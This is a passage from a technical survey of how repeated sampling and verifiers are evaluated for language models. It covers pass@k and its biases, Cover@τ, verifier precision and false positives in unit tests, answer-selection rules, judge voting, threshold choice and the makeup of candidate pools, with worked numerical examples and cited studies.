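Verified success stops improving at about ten samples, but the shortfall nearly triples between 10 and 1,000 samples, even though the verifier stays the same. Almost all of this increase comes from the hardest problem. A thousand attempts at it will almost certainly include a correct program, but the verifier accepts about 75 wrong programs for every correct one, so the system rarely returns a correct one. Shortfalls measured at different values of k are therefore not comparable, even for the same generator and verifier.

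### Guessing at large k

When answers are easy to guess, a generator with no ability can have a high pass@k. A program that guesses at random among four options has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@10 of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.94. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of questions the generator has any chance of answering correctly. A language model gives every token some probability, so in principle this share is close to 100 per cent. In practice, many researchers, including Chen and colleagues, exclude the least probable tokens when sampling, so the limit depends partly on where they set the cut-off.

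This problem became important in a dispute about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Such training usually raises pass@1, but the original model often overtakes the trained one when both get very many attempts. Some researchers concluded that the original model could solve more problems and that training had narrowed its abilities. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Pass@k* that the original model may only be making more varied guesses. On one set of probability problems, a model that had not been trained for the task reached a pass@k of 100 per cent with 8,192 attempts per problem. But the correct answers in the test set took only 30 different values, and someone guessing uniformly among them would reach 97 per cent with 100 attempts.

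*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 to limit the effect of lucky guesses. An upper limit of 32 is too high for multiple-choice questions, since a guesser with four options is almost certain to succeed within 32 attempts. The same limit may be too low for programming, because luck is unlikely to produce a program that passes a thorough set of tests, and even a success rate of 0.005 probably reflects some ability. A better safeguard is to report what a random guesser would score at the same k.

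### Requiring a minimum reliability

Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model answers correctly with a probability of at least τ. They compare two hypothetical models. Model A is right half the time on every question, while model B is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.50. Model A scores higher on pass@10 (0.999 to 0.50) and Cover@0.2 (1.00 to 0.50), but model B scores higher on Cover@0.8 (0.50 to 0).

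Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ

When k is 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. When k is 10, thresholds below 0.2 receive 89 per cent of the weight. As k grows, pass@k therefore depends more on questions that the model answers only occasionally.

The ranking of training methods changed with the threshold. On a set of calculus problems, GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, had the highest pass@1 (59.7 per cent) and the highest Cover@0.2 (66.0 per cent). At a threshold of 0.8, it scored 48.7 per cent, behind a method designed to keep the model's answers varied (56.3 per cent) and PPO, an older method (55.7 per cent). A developer who expects users to ask each question once and trust the answer might reasonably prefer either of those two methods.

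Cover@τ removes guessing only if the threshold τ is above a guesser's success rate. On four-option questions that rate is 0.25, so a random guesser has a Cover@0.2 of 100 per cent. The measure also needs many samples per question. With only ten samples, a model whose true success rate on a question is 0.75 will get at least eight right 53 per cent of the time, and the question will then wrongly count towards Cover@0.8.

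### Uneven difficulty

The success rates on the three Codex problems average 0.36. If all three had that rate, pass@10 would be 0.99, but it is 0.63. Extra attempts add little on an easy problem the model has already solved and rarely help on one it almost never solves. For a given pass@1, pass@k is therefore highest when all questions are equally hard.

Iyengar (2026) measured this effect in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* on 128 competition mathematics problems, using 10,000 published answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. On average, the model solved a problem in 27 per cent of attempts. If its chance of success were 27 per cent on every problem, it would solve 96 per cent of them within ten attempts. The measured rates give only 61 per cent, mainly because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Coverage reaches 98 per cent with enough samples, but majority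 voting over the model's answers stays near 43 per cent.

Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding a second generator. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across the 128 problems. Combining the two models added 1.6 points, but would have added about 5 if their failures had been independent.

Uneven difficulty can also shrink the selection shortfall. In the original worked example, the shortfall with eight samples was 0.35. In the variant where the generator is right 80 per cent of the time on half the questions and never on the others, pass@1 and the verifier are unchanged, but pass@8 falls from 0.98 to 0.50 and the shortfall is only 0.04. A small shortfall may therefore mean only that some questions are easy for the generator and others impossible, which leaves the verifier few chances to choose a wrong answer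 when a correct one is available.

### Succeeding every time

A user who relies on a model for routine work may care more about whether it succeeds in all k attempts than whether it succeeds in at least one. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, it succeeds in all k attempts with probability pᵏ. Uneven difficulty raises the average of pᵏ across questions. The imaginary model B succeeds ten times in a row on half of its questions, while model A does so on one question in a thousand.

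*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reliability on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and they scored 100 per cent on the paper's measure of succeeding at least once within a family. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to answer all four variants correctly in all four attempts. Across all 18 models, the at-least-once score was 7.6 to 80.1 points higher than this stricter score.

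If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get all sixteen answers right in only about 61 per cent of families. The best models' strict scores were much higher because their errors were concentrated in a minority of families, many of them involving visual perception. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an initial panel had got wrong, so the results probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The difference between the two scores involves no verifier and measures only how consistently a model produces correct answers.

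Estimates of this quantity need a correction like the one for pass@k, but in the opposite direction. If eight out of ten answers are correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only correct answers, which gives an estimate of 0.22. Raising the observed rate of 0.8 to the fifth power gives 0.33, and this shortcut overestimates on average. It can have a smaller standard error than the unbiased formula, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that this does not make it more accurate, because standard errors do not include bias.

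Neither unbiased formula works when there are fewer than k samples per question. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this is common with large benchmarks and large values of k, so researchers have to extrapolate. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) extrapolate by estimating how success rates vary across questions. They fit a curve built from one to four beta distributions to the number of correct answers on each question, then calculate what the curve implies for larger k.

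Tironi and colleagues tested the method on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks, using five answers per question to predict results for 60. They predicted the probability of succeeding in all 60 attempts and the average of pass@1 to pass@60. Using the observed rates directly gave average errors of 13 to 15 points, depending on the dataset, while the fitted curve gave errors of 1.4 to 6.6 points. They still recommend the direct formulas whenever there are at least k samples. Extrapolation is also very uncertain on small benchmarks. With five answers to each of 30 competition problems, the 95 per cent intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

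### Choosing a number of samples from a curve

Developers often plot verified success against the number of samples and choose the number at which the curve stops rising. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examines how much data this choice requires. Its curves show how often the answer with the highest verifier score among the first k samples is correct, for every k up to a maximum such as 64.

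An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is reliable for a value of k that the developer fixed in advance. But if the developer picks the highest of 64 estimates, that estimate is likely to be too high by chance, and its interval does not account for this. A confidence band that contains the entire curve with 95 per cent probability solves the problem, because it holds for whichever k the developer chooses. Resampling the existing answers is a common way to build such a band, but it was not quite reliable enough. In tests where Sarkar and Baichoo knew the exact curve, the band missed part of it in 58 of 925 runs, or 6.3 per cent instead of the intended 5.

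Valid bands can require a huge number of answers, but much of that sampling is avoidable. The generator in the earlier example is right 80 per cent of the time on half the questions and never on the others. For one answer to a randomly chosen question, the variance of the result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. Differences between questions account for 0.16 of this, and randomness in the answers to a given question accounts for only 0.08. In the datasets that Sarkar and Baichoo studied, differences between questions typically accounted for about three quarters of the variance at k = 64.

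A benchmark is a fixed list, so an experimenter can remove this part of the uncertainty by sampling every question equally often. Sarkar and Baichoo's method draws two separate series of answers to each question and uses the disagreements between them to measure the remaining randomness. It stops extending the series once the band is narrow enough at the larger values of k.

The new method was tested on 100 multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science, with up to 64 samples per question and a band extending about 3 points either side of the estimate. Drawing 64 answers to each question, 6,400 in all, gives an unbiased estimate of every point on the curve but no such guarantee. A standard design that fixes the sample size in advance needs 192,000 answers, at a cost of $4.61. The new method needed an average of 79,133, at a cost of $1.91. But when a band of about 6 points either side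 was enough, it needed more answers than the best alternative on all 185 stored datasets in the main comparison. The savings also apply only to claims about the listed questions, because claims about new questions must account for differences between questions.

The verifier in this study was the generator's own average log-probability per token. As k went from 1 to 64, pass@k rose from 73.6 to 96.0 per cent, but the accuracy of the verifier's chosen answer rose only to 76.7 per cent. The estimated shortfall is 19.3 points, and the bands show with at least 90 per cent confidence that it exceeds 12. This is strong evidence that the verifier missed many correct answers, but not that a better one could have found them by recognising sound reasoning, because some may have been lucky guesses. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, and random guessing among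 ten options would find the right one within 64 attempts 99.9 per cent of the time.

### A Bayesian alternative

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes abandoning pass@k for ranking models. Its method starts with a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believes about a model's success rate before seeing any answers. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With this prior, the estimated rate after c correct answers out of n is (c + 1) / (n + 2), so two correct answers out of ten give 0.25. The method also gives a range of plausible values for the average over all questions, and the paper advises against declaring one model better than another when their ranges overlap.

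With a uniform prior, this method always ranks models in the same order as their average accuracy, but it also provides a measure of uncertainty that works with few samples. Hariri and colleagues compared 11 models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 attempts per problem, and measured how many attempts each method needed before its ranking settled into the final one. The Bayesian method needed about 27 attempts on average on one competition and 44 on another, while pass@k needed about 49 and 70. On the remaining two, pass@k often failed to reach the final ranking.

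That comparison favours the Bayesian method, because the "final" ranking was based on average accuracy over all 80 attempts. Pass@k measures coverage, so it can legitimately rank models differently, as it does for the imaginary models A and B. The Bayesian method is well suited to estimating pass@1, which is the baseline for verification gain. But two generators with the same average accuracy can have very different coverage, so measuring the selection shortfall still requires an estimate of pass@k.

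## Verifier precision and recall

Pass@1 and pass@k describe the generator. To calculate what a verifier adds, we also need its true positive rate r, or recall, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate f, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The worked example uses r = 0.80, f = 0.30 and p = 0.40, where p is pass@1. The formulas hold for a single question or for a set of equally hard questions.

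### Gain and relative gain

Of all the answers a generator writes, a share rp is correct and accepted, and a share f(1 − p) is wrong and accepted. The acceptance rate is therefore

s = rp + f(1 − p)

and precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is rp / s. Subtracting p gives p(r − s) / s. Since r − s equals (1 − p)(r − f), the verification gain is

gain = p(1 − p)(r − f) / s

Dividing by the room for improvement, 1 − p, leaves

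relative gain = p(r − f) / s

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives the same gain by starting from a perfect verifier and calculating how far an imperfect one falls short. The difference r − f, between the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers, is Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. The gain has the same sign as this difference, so filtering makes the results worse if the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

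The next table applies the verifier from the worked example to three generators.

| pass@1 | Acceptance rate | Precision | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

The verifier is identical in every row. Its gain is largest when p is about 0.38, because a weaker generator gives it few correct answers to find and a stronger one leaves few errors to remove. The relative gain keeps rising with p towards a limit of 1 − f/r, which is 0.625 here. Both measures depend on the generator as well as the verifier, so a study that pairs verifiers with different generators can rank the verifiers wrongly by either measure.

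The ratio r/f does describe the verifier alone. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by this ratio, here 8/3. At a pass@1 of 0.40, this raises the odds from 2:3 to 16:9, which corresponds to a precision of 0.64. The same factor applies in the other two rows.

### More samples

Suppose the system draws N answers, returns a random one of those the verifier accepts, and fails if it accepts none. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, and an accepted answer is correct with probability rp / s. Multiplying the two gives

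verified success = (rp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Iyengar proves this formula, and a longer one for several generators, assuming that answers to the same question are independent. As N grows, verified success rises towards the verifier's precision but never exceeds it. In the worked example, verified success is 0.32 with one sample, 0.48 with two, 0.60 with four and 0.64 with eight. With one sample, it is below the pass@1 of 0.40 because the verifier rejects a fifth of the correct answers and the system has no other answer to return.

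Once the verifier accepts an answer, further sampling cannot improve the result. Iyengar simulated a system that attempts competitive programming problems and stops at the first program the verifier accepts. It solved about as many problems as a system that always used its full budget, while using 5 to 25 per cent less.

Recall mainly affects how many samples the system needs. Mukherjee and colleagues show that it takes 1/s samples on average to get an acceptance, which is two in the example. A verifier that accepted both correct and wrong answers half as often would have the same precision of 0.64 but would need four samples. If f is zero, the ceiling is 1 at any recall above zero, and rejecting correct answers only adds computation. But extra sampling does not remove false positives.

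A verifier that outputs scores can trade one kind of error for the other by changing its threshold. Suppose the verifier in the worked example outputs scores and normally uses the middle of three thresholds, all of which have a Youden's index of 0.50.

| Threshold | r | f | Ceiling | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
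| Middle | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

The lenient threshold is best for one or two samples, the middle one for four and the strict one for eight. Iyengar found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real software issues. With one attempt per issue, rejecting fixes that a language model scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent. A planning method fitted to other issues from the benchmark selected no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

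### False positives in unit tests

One task in HumanEval, the set of programming problems written to test Codex, is to return only the positive numbers in a list. A small model called CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also turned every number into an integer, so 2.5 would become 2. The program passed the benchmark's tests because they contained only whole numbers.

This example comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, in which Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often such programs pass the verifier. As the verifier, they used the original unit tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. They used much larger test suites for the same tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to determine which programs were correct. For most models, they collected 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

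Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and precision rose almost linearly with pass@1. Several models had precision below the pass@1 of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. These models cannot match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many programs they write, because their verified success cannot exceed their precision.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. But precision would be lower for weaker models even if the tests accepted the same share of every model's wrong programs, because a weaker model writes more wrong programs for each correct one. In a simplified version of their data for Llama 3.1 8B, the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Precision is then 0.96 on tasks that the model gets right 87 per cent of the time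 and 0.37 on tasks that it gets right 13 per cent of the time.

Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, and a more thorough test suite would raise the ceiling for every model. The human-written tests in this study had no false negatives. Tests written by a language model might also reject correct programs, and the study does not establish how that would change the results.

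### The cost of a wrong answer

In the formula above, drawing more samples never lowers verified success. Yet Stroebl and colleagues report that the best number of attempts is often below ten, even if computation is free. This result depends on their assumed scoring, in which a correct program earns one point, a wrong program that passes the tests loses c points, and a task without a passing program scores zero. They tried values of c from 0 to 8. When c was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison.

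Under this scoring, an accepted answer is worth returning only if precision is above c / (1 + c). The verifier in the worked example has a precision of 0.64, so it breaks even when c is about 1.8. If all tasks were equally hard, the best policy would be either to keep sampling until an answer passes or not to answer at all. The optimal number of attempts is low because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones in its first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where most accepted programs are wrong.

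In the simplified data for Llama 3.1 8B, 58 per cent of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The first attempt produces an accepted correct program on 56 per cent of all tasks and an accepted wrong one on 11 per cent. The third attempt, made only if the tests rejected the first two programs, adds accepted correct programs on 2.8 per cent of all tasks and accepted wrong ones on 3.9 per cent. If an accepted correct program earns one point and an accepted wrong one loses one point, it is best to stop after two attempts. If a wrong one loses less than about 0.6 points, every further attempt is worth making.

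The optimum was much higher for the Code Llama and Command model families, especially when the cost c was low, so "fewer than ten" is not a general limit on useful sampling. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also give no evidence about which value of c applies to real software. It may be far above 1 where a bug could become a security hole, and close to zero where a programmer will review the code anyway.

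### Stronger generators and the same tests

Iyengar reanalysed the same programs in 2026 and appeared to find the opposite trend in false positives. On HumanEval, the false positive rate rose from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between pass@1 and the false positive rate was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. The false positive rate also rose with pass@1 across three models on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems that was not in the original study.

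Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two papers divide by different totals. Iyengar reports f, the share of wrong programs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. Suppose Vicuna-7B writes correct programs 10 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 85 per cent, and the tests accept every correct program. Out of 1,000 programs, Vicuna-7B writes 900 wrong ones, of which about 14 pass, so 12 per cent of its passing programs are wrong. GPT-4o writes 150 wrong ones, of which about 47 pass, so 5 per cent of its passing programs are wrong. The stronger generator therefore has a higher f, even though a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong.

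Wrong programs from weaker models pass the tests less often, which is evidence against the idea that weaker models are better at exploiting gaps in the tests. A weak model has a lower ceiling because it makes more errors. The rate at which wrong programs pass, f, depends on the generator as well as the test suite. A developer who measures f with one generator and then switches to a stronger one will probably underestimate the share of wrong programs that pass.

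For verifiers that give scores, setting a separate threshold for each generator may solve the problem. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. The difference disappeared when each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90 per cent of its correct answers passed. The reward models had tended to give the larger model's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no threshold to adjust. Iyengar's comparison covers only two generators from one family, so it is weak evidence about scored verifiers in general.

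### Rules for choosing an answer

Returning any accepted answer ignores differences in score among the accepted ones. Many systems return the answer with the highest score instead. To calculate the result, Iyengar sorts the scores into bins from lowest to highest and defines R_b as the probability that a single answer falls in bin b or a lower one. The highest of N scores falls in bin b with probability R_bᴺ − R_{b−1}ᴺ, so

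verified success = Σ_b (R_bᴺ − R_{b−1}ᴺ) × (precision in bin b)

As N grows, this approaches the precision in the top bin alone. The table shows how much that can matter, using two invented verifiers. It gives the number of correct and wrong answers in each bin, out of 100.

| Score | Verifier A, correct / wrong | Verifier B, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 12 / 2 | 2 / 6 |
| Medium | 20 / 16 | 30 / 12 |
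| Low | 8 / 42 | 8 / 42 |

If the system accepts medium and high scores, both verifiers have the r of 0.80 and f of 0.30 from the worked example, and both reach 0.64 with eight samples. If it returns the highest-scoring answer, verifier A reaches 0.77 with eight samples and approaches 0.86 as the number of samples grows. Verifier B peaks at 0.55 with four samples, drops to 0.49 with eight and approaches 0.25. The smaller verifier of Cobbe and colleagues similarly made worse choices beyond about 400 candidates. Recall and the false positive rate at a single threshold cannot predict such a decline, because they do not show which wrong answers get the top scores.

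Real verifiers can behave like A on one task and like B on another. Iyengar sampled answers from a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters and picked the one that Weaver, the combination of 33 verifiers described earlier, scored highest. On MATH-500, the chosen answer was right 86 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the number of samples, compared with about 81 per cent when choosing among answers that a language model judge had accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 per cent when using a single judge's verdict.

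Other rules judge each candidate partly by using the other candidates. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that takes as input the generator's internal representations of all the candidates before it scores any of them. With 64 candidates per problem, it improved accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by up to 6 per cent relative to strong baselines. The formulas above do not cover such a verifier because its score for an answer depends on the other answers in the batch.

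A tournament needs no scores at all. In the version that Song and colleagues tested, five rounds of comparing answers in pairs reduce 32 answers to one. If the verifier picks the correct answer with probability q whenever exactly one of a pair is correct, a round changes the share of correct answers from p to

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

With q at 0.70, a share that starts at 0.40 rises to 0.50 after one round, 0.69 after three and 0.85 after five. The share keeps rising towards 1 as long as q stays above 0.50.

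In practice q is unlikely to stay constant, because the verifier has already misjudged the wrong answers that survive. Song and colleagues found that each round generally added less than the one before. On school arithmetic, five rounds changed the accuracy of their 21 models by between −1.0 and +7.8 percentage points, so false positives still affect a tournament.

### Several calls to a judge

A developer can also ask a judge the same question several times and accept an answer if most of the verdicts are positive. If the verdicts were independent, a majority vote of three in the worked example would accept 90 per cent of correct answers and 22 per cent of wrong ones, and precision would rise from 0.64 to 0.73.

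Repeated verdicts are rarely independent, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again. Suppose the judge accepts 40 per cent of wrong answers on three calls out of four and always rejects the rest. A single call then accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers on average, but a majority vote over many calls accepts 40 per cent. If 40 per cent of all answers are correct and the judge always accepts the same 80 per cent of them, the majority vote lowers precision from 0.64 to 0.57.

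Iyengar gives the exact condition. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that one call accepts, and T_k and F_k the shares that a majority of k calls accepts, where k is odd. The majority lowers precision if and only if

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

A rise in false positives is not enough by itself, since acceptances of correct answers may rise by a larger factor.

To test the condition, Iyengar used stored verdicts from eight language model judges and treated each call as a random choice among them. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent for wrong answers, a factor of 1.05, and from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent for correct answers, a factor of 1.03. The ceiling fell on 61 per cent of the problems, although its average barely moved. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, going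 from one call to nine cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised it for correct answers by 7 per cent. Verified success improved by 1.2 points with four samples and 4.8 points with 64.

These comparisons hold the number of samples constant, but the money spent on judge calls could instead buy more samples. When each call cost as much as generating an answer, a fixed nine calls was never the best choice. On MATH-500, it was 1.7 points below the best use of the same budget, and on GPQA it was 3.8 points below.

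Requiring every verifier to accept an answer is stricter than requiring a majority. If two independent verifiers both have the rates in the worked example, 64 per cent of correct answers and 9 per cent of wrong ones pass both, which raises precision to 0.83 and lowers the acceptance rate to 0.31. Song and colleagues combined three ways of prompting a model to judge its own answers. For the Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters, each method alone gave a gain of 2.1 to 2.5 points on school arithmetic, and keeping only answers that passed all three gave 3.7. The improvement was much smaller than would be expected from independent checks, but the three methods' outputs were only weakly correlated, so they did not all make the same mistakes.

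### When the verifier rejects everything

Every accept-or-reject system needs a rule for questions where the verifier rejects every answer. Iyengar counts these questions as failures. Lu and colleagues keep the last of up to ten attempts. Another option is to draw a new answer and return it unchecked, which amounts to falling back on pass@1.

The table compares these three conventions for the middle and strict thresholds from the earlier example.

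| If all answers are rejected | Middle, N = 2 | Middle, N = 8 | Strict, N = 2 | Strict, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a failure | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Return the last attempt | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Return a fresh, unchecked answer | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

With two samples and the strict threshold, the verification gain depends on what happens when the verifier rejects both. It is −0.04 if the question is counted as wrong, +0.12 if the last attempt is returned, and +0.22 if a fresh answer is returned. A fresh answer is correct 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an answer the verifier has already rejected, but it requires one more sample. Using the generator's average pass@1 over a whole benchmark to estimate the fresh answer's accuracy tends to overstate success, because the questions without an accepted answer are usually harder than average.

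Some rules fall between these. Mukherjee and colleagues analyse a system that draws N + 1 answers and checks N of them. If it rejects all N, it returns any one of the N + 1, and its success depends on whether that is the unchecked answer or a rejected one. Kim and colleagues generate many solutions in parallel and stop as soon as an intermediate answer scores above a threshold. If none does, they return the best-scoring final answer.

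The choice should depend on the intended use. If a product must always give an answer, it can return its best guess from a rejected batch, so there is no reason to count that batch as a failure. If a system can pass the question to a person, returning nothing may be better. Stroebl and colleagues reflect this in their scoring by giving an unanswered task zero points and a wrong answer a negative score.

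Highest-score selection always returns an answer, so it avoids the problem and can look better than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, it beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 1.8 points with one attempt and by 4.4 points with 16. With one attempt there is nothing to select, so the entire 1.8-point advantage came from counting rejected fixes as failures.

### Choosing the threshold

Changing the threshold can also turn a measured gain into a loss. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 14B score its own solutions to school arithmetic problems by the probability it gave to the word "Correct". Accuracy fell by 2.0 points when they kept the top 30 per cent of solutions to each problem, and by 5.6 points when they kept the top 20 per cent. With a fixed cut-off of 0.7, accuracy rose by 2.4 points, but with a cut-off of 0.8 it fell by 1.1.

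Trying several thresholds and reporting the best result overstates the gain on average, as does choosing the number of samples from the highest point of a curve. Suppose a verifier's true gain is zero at each of four thresholds, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the four measurements will average about +1.0 points. Results at neighbouring thresholds usually share much of their error, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

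Song and colleagues plotted the gain against the threshold for each way of judging. For the probability of "Correct" and for tournaments, the gain tended to rise and then fall as selection became stricter. For scores from 1 to 10, it kept rising. They say they reported their results at the optimal thresholds, which exposes those results to this bias. The bias is probably small in their main comparison, because they applied one threshold per way of judging to all 21 models, and a shared threshold cannot fit each model's random errors. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the shared threshold, which kept the top 20 per cent, gave the worst of its four results.

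They also suggest finding the threshold on a small model and applying it to a larger one, since the best value was the same for most of their models. This saves computation, but if both models answer the same questions, the threshold may still be overfitted to those questions. They do not expect the best threshold on one task to be the best on another.

The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on some questions and measure the gain on others. Kim and colleagues suggest cross-validation, which repeats this with a different group of questions held out each time. Iyengar chose thresholds for SWE-bench Verified on half of the issues and tested them on the other half. The chosen thresholds scored within 0.33 points of the best threshold in hindsight, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 2.6 points below it. Both gaps are probably slightly overestimated, because the best threshold was picked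 from several by its score on the same test issues.

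## Which answers the verifier is tested on

The formulas for verification gain use a verifier's true and false positive rates as inputs. Researchers measure these rates by showing the verifier a set of answers, called the candidate pool, and comparing its verdicts with the answer key. The same verifier can have very different rates on another pool, so "90 per cent accurate" describes its performance on a particular pool.

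### Class balance

A program that labels every answer wrong is 90 per cent accurate on a pool in which 90 per cent of the answers are wrong. The mix of correct and wrong answers can also reverse the ranking of two verifiers. Suppose a lenient verifier accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones, while a strict verifier accepts 60 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If 90 per cent of the pool is wrong, the strict verifier is 87 per cent accurate and the lenient one is 55 per cent accurate. If 90 per cent of the pool is correct, the lenient verifier is 91 per cent accurate and the strict one is 63 per cent accurate.

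One remedy is to test the verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so that giving every answer the same verdict scores 50 per cent. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers to each question from each generator and gave the verifiers eight of them, four correct and four wrong where possible. Davidson and colleagues instead keep the share of wrong answers that they expect from users, and subtract from the verifier's score what it would get by always giving the more common verdict.

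The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a verifier is any good. The verifier in the worked example accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, so it is 71 per cent accurate on a pool that is 90 per cent wrong. Davidson and colleagues' correction turns this accuracy into −0.19, while the verifier's balanced accuracy is 0.75. Someone who needs a verdict on every answer would make fewer mistakes by rejecting them all. That wouldn't help anyone find a correct answer, but the verifier would, because 23 per cent of the answers it accepts are correct, compared with 10 per cent of the pool.

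### Hard questions and strong generators

Answers in a balanced pool still differ in how easy they are to judge. *Variation in Verification* (ICLR 2026) examines what else affects a verifier's error rates. The study used 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning questions. GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters served as both generators and verifiers. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers defined a question's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 generators.

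Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers when the question was easier, but how often they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they reject correct answers to problems they cannot solve. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the small model's answer.

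This way of checking can be worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, and it rejects a wrong answer only when that answer differs from its own, which happens half the time if the choices are random. Its balanced accuracy is 0.25, and with ten options it would be 0.44. Zhou and colleagues use this argument to explain why balanced accuracy fell below 0.50 on the hard reasoning questions, some of which had only three options.

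The generator's strength affected the verifier's judgments most when the answers were wrong. To compare generators fairly, the test used only questions that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, with one wrong answer per question drawn from each. As the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model.

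Another problem illustrates a possible reason. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added the odd sums to the even ones and concluded that the sum is always even. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, detected the contradiction. GPT-4o missed the case where both people pick 2, but the rest of its solution followed from that mistake, and the verifier accepted it.

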